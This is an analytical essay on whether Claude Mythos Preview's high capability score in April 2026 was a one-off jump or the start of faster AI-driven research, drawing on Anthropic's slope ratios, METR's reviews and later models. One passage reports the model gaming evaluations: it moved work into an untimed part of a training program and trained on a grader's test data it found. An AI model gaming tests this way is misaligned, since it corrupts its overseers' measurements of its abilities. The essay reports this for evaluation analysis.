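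A known cause is useful if it predicts something besides the high score. The reasoning explanation predicted that models would improve further with more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and that models without either would lag behind. A one-time budget increase would predict a jump that matters less as competitors catch up. But explanations are easy to invent after a surprising result, so a plausible cause shouldn't outweigh the evidence if successors' scores return to the old trend.

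The wait for successors depends on how large a change the analyst wants to detect. On the ECI, records scatter around the trend line by about 1.2 points and appear roughly every seven weeks. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the analyst would need three records at the new pace, covering 14 weeks, to distinguish the two rates at about two standard errors. If the pace rose by only half, to 21 points a year, the analyst would need five records, or about six and a half months.

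## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. At the time, the score could have been a fluke, a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from less than twofold to more than fourfold, and narrowed only after seven months of later models.

### April 2026: one score and two very different slopes

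In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic introduced the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI uses Epoch's statistical method and takes most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch's public data, but most of its several hundred benchmarks are internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so the link between the two scales is weak.

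Anthropic wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own research enough to produce two years of progress in one. It took the best-scoring configuration of each Claude model, kept only the models that had set a record, chose a breakpoint, and fitted one line to the earlier records and another to the later ones. It then calculated

slope ratio = late slope / early slope

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The later breakpoint gives a much higher ratio because the rise to the same high score is measured over two months instead of more than four.

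Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. For the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic drew a line through the eight record scores up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not set a record and could not affect the slope ratio.

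The table uses these figures to estimate the ratios a one-off jump would have produced. It assumes that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were exactly on the old line and that the underlying pace never changed.

| Breakpoint | Anthropic's ratio | Ratio from a one-off jump of 5.8 points | Same jump, with Opus 4.7 in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.86 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.28 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

A jump alone would have given ratios about as high as the ones Anthropic found, so in April the slope ratio measured little more than Mythos Preview's distance from the line. Masking made the result look more dramatic, since adding Opus 4.7 to the fit would have cut the higher ratio by more than a third. Anthropic warned that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

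Anthropic also checked whether the score was sound. It refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and tried removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also rebuilt the index as it would have looked on each past release date, to see whether every new model had at first looked like a break from the trend. Mythos Preview still appeared above the old trend, but with large error bars, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic was most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look more or less exceptional.

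Cheating was another possible source of error. In a test of how much a model can speed up a training program, Mythos Preview moved the work to an untimed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded the runs it had flagged as invalid, and people checked all the top-scoring ones.

The remaining results were uneven. On the speed-up test, the average rose from 34-fold for Opus 4.6 to 52-fold for Mythos Preview, a smaller proportional gain than from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. On a robot-control test, the score rose from 21 to 31, after a gain of only 1.5 points with the previous release.

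### What each explanation predicted

At least five explanations were plausible that spring, and they made different predictions about later models:

| Explanation | What it predicted |
|---|---|
| Chance | Anthropic's next models return to the old line and don't match Mythos Preview until about September |
| Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Fast gains for Anthropic, but little change in the industry's record |
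| A larger model | A step up for models of that size, then the old pace, with smaller Claude models staying near the old line |
| Gains mostly in agentic coding (writing and running code over many steps) | A big lead on the AECI and a smaller one on indices with more mathematics |
| AI speeding up research | New models move further and further above the old line |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The writer Benjamin Todd thought that chance, catching up and an unusually large training run were the most plausible. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger.

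Opus 4.7's position near the old line supported the idea that size mattered. It was little evidence of whether AI was speeding up research, because Opus 4.7 came out too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace. Interviews with the people behind the main advances indicated that AI had given them little help. Any help would have come from earlier, weaker models, because Mythos Preview did not yet exist. Several early reports of major research contributions by the new model turned out to be exaggerated when Anthropic checked them.

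The company's fourth argument concerned productivity. In a survey, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. But research also depends on computing power for experiments, and Anthropic calculated that this gain would speed up overall progress less than twofold. A doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true productivity gain at about 1.6 times. Todd estimates that this would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times.

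The interviews were the most direct evidence, but Anthropic shared the details only with external reviewers because publishing them would have revealed its research methods. The public therefore could not check the main reason for ruling out AI as the cause.

### April to June: close to the industry's trend

Mythos Preview looked much less unusual on the public ECI. Outside estimates put it at about 161, and Todd had heard that this was slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch's September trend line is at about 159.5 for 7 April, so a score of 161 would have been only 1.5 points above it, well within the usual range.

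The estimate converted Anthropic's own AECI figures to the public scale, so it was not an independent measurement, but it was compared with a different trend line. Anthropic's trend line ran through Claude models only, while Epoch's ran through the industry's record-setting models, most of which belonged to OpenAI and Google. A model could be far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and still be close to the industry's trend, as expected under the catching-up explanation.

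Epoch AI's frontier table omits Mythos Preview because Epoch has not published a score for it, not because anyone removed it as an outlier. Epoch tested the model before the announcement, but Anthropic did not release it to the public, so Epoch probably lacked the four mid-range benchmark results that the index requires. Adding a record of 161 on 7 April would raise the reasoning-era slope only from 14.2 to 14.4 points a year.

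The estimate METR added to its chart in May was compatible with both the old trend and a leap above it. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at no less than 16 hours, which was at the edge of what its tasks could measure, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every 110 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the model would have reached about 18 hours. Todd had predicted around 40 hours from the model's AECI score. Both figures are well within the interval.

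Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, followed on 9 June. It was the first model of this class in Epoch's data and scored 162.5, half a point above the trend line. If Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points ahead of the whole industry in April, an equally good model would have been more than 3 points above the line in June. An industry-wide leap in April is therefore unlikely.

It did not rule out a real lead in coding. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch's index comes more from mathematics.

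### Autumn 2026: the successors arrive

Anthropic's public position changed little over the summer. Its August risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic conceded that the true speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

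METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still described the model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends.

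The published slope ratios then rose with each update. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's figure was at least 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. METR followed on 5 November with an estimate of 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Even these ratios alone could not rule out a one-off jump. Suppose releases were evenly spaced and the records kept rising by 13.6 points a year, plus one 5.8-point jump halfway through the last year. A line fitted to that year would be about 1.5 or 1.6 times as steep as the old one, depending on whether the two lines have to meet. That is close to the Opus 5.5 figure and to the bottom of METR's interval.

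The newest models provided a better test. If progress had returned to its old pace after a one-off jump, Anthropic's best model should have been about 7 AECI points above Mythos Preview by early October. At 1.9 times the old pace, it would have been about 13 points above. The public models' scores alone were still consistent with a one-off jump. METR could also use three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their scores were too high for a one-off jump followed by the old pace.

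The three models were not entirely independent evidence, though. dprkay (2026) pointed out in *dprkay's Shortform* that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as two public models and score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. They are probably variants of the same underlying models.

Including internal models only at the end of the curve may also have steepened it a little. But Anthropic had already estimated about 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, so most of the measured acceleration didn't depend on them. They mattered mainly for distinguishing a lasting change from a jump.

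Anthropic changed its own interpretation on 9 November, four days after METR's report, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The two are the same model with different safeguards, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the system card's finding that a change of slope now fits the AECI scores better than the one-time jump Anthropic had reported earlier. The new ratio was 1.88, with an interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and it was at least 2 in 32 of 100 refits.

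The new model's score also fits a faster pace. thezvi's description implies that it scored a little under 5 points above Mythos 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. The old pace would have added 2.6 points in that time, and 1.9 times that pace would have added 4.9. The error bars are too wide for one pair of models to establish whether progress sped up, but this comparison doesn't need any unreleased models.

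The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for accelerated research. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. thezvi objected that the existing evidence was enough to conclude the threshold had been met.

### What METR could and could not show

METR based its headline figure on benchmark scores, but its overall judgement also drew on about 15 interviews and on internal data about training, computing power and spending. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement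 within the team.

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration might be wrong, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. The estimate might be too high because the AECI favours tasks with checkable answers, because causes other than AI contributed, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It might be too low because some growth rates had risen further in recent months, because automating more research could speed up progress again, or because AECI gains had sometimes understated real-world effects.

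The cause is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR also thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began. In informal polls, employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

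Anthropic's redactions make the cause of the speed-up especially hard to check. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. dprkay noted that in the public version, an Anthropic researcher's preferred explanation appears only as a "redacted non-AI factor". Two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

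Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would have helped other developers go faster and increased the danger.

### Three objections

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it, and found that the scores fit well with later progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the figure to 1.69. If so, the acceleration is real, but METR's figure of 1.9 includes part of a one-time gain. dprkay still suspected that the pace had recently reached about twice the old rate,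 after a slower acceleration earlier in 2026.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024), accepts that Anthropic sped up but suggests an older cause. OpenAI's models improved about twice as fast after the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speed-up from the same technique, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with Anthropic's coming a year later. The break is visible even in Anthropic's public ECI scores, so it doesn't depend on the company's choice of internal benchmarks.

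This version of the catching-up explanation fits Fable 5's near-normal score and is compatible with METR's caveat about slow early progress. If it is correct, Anthropic's new pace should stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas the pace should keep increasing if AI is automating more and more of the research.

The public index doesn't yet show whether the industry's frontier is speeding up again or Anthropic has only taken the lead with a somewhat steeper trend of its own. Fable 5.2's score of 174 on Globaia's chart is at the top of the range that the old industry trend allowed, which could fit either explanation.

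The third objection is that benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that models completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Anthropic had not published comparable data. This objection limits what we can infer from a doubled AECI slope, but it doesn't show that the slope failed to double.

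### Model size and the search for another measure

It has become harder to explain the whole trend by saying that Anthropic simply trained a much larger model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount.

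Kaplan's figures don't rule out an unusually large training run for Mythos Preview, because "most" allows exceptions. As dprkay notes, METR's finding on compute may mean only that faster growth in compute did not cause the steeper slope, so extra compute could still have contributed to a jump in April. Size therefore remains a plausible reason for the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but it is a poor explanation for seven months of faster progress.

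Perplexity, a measure proposed by OpenAI, could help to separate such causes. It measures how well a model predicts text after its main training phase, before developers teach it to reason or use tools. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that perplexity on OpenAI's chart changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved rapidly from GPT-5.3 onwards. A similar series from Anthropic could show whether Mythos Preview's lead came from the main training phase. But perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning, and figures from different companies are hard to compare because each company splits text into units differently.

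### Which evidence proved informative

Mythos Preview's distance from the old trend line was the most striking evidence in April, but any of the five explanations could account for it. Anthropic's checks with different benchmarks made simple measurement error a less likely explanation, but they could not show what would happen next.

Within weeks, comparing the estimate of 161 with other companies' models suggested that Anthropic had not moved far ahead of the industry, and Fable 5's score supported this in June. Opus 4.7 provided evidence within nine days about the difference between Anthropic's larger and smaller models, but taking it as proof that the company's pace had not changed would have been a mistake. METR's time horizon added little because its interval was too wide.

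Results from successor models were needed to tell whether Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump or part of a faster trend, and that took until the autumn. METR's staff could see evidence from internal models earlier than the public, but they published it only four days before Anthropic reached the same conclusion in its system card for Mythos 5.2, so outsiders gained very little time from it. The cause is still unresolved because the best evidence for distinguishing AI-driven research from catching up remains confidential.

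The lower of Anthropic's April ratios, 1.86, turned out to be almost exactly right, as the November ratios were 1.9 and 1.88. Its late slope of 28.8 points a year is also close to the slope of about 29 on METR's chart. This was partly luck, since a one-off jump would have given much the same ratio in April. The higher April estimate implied a gain of about 34 points over the next six months, more than twice what METR's later slope implies.
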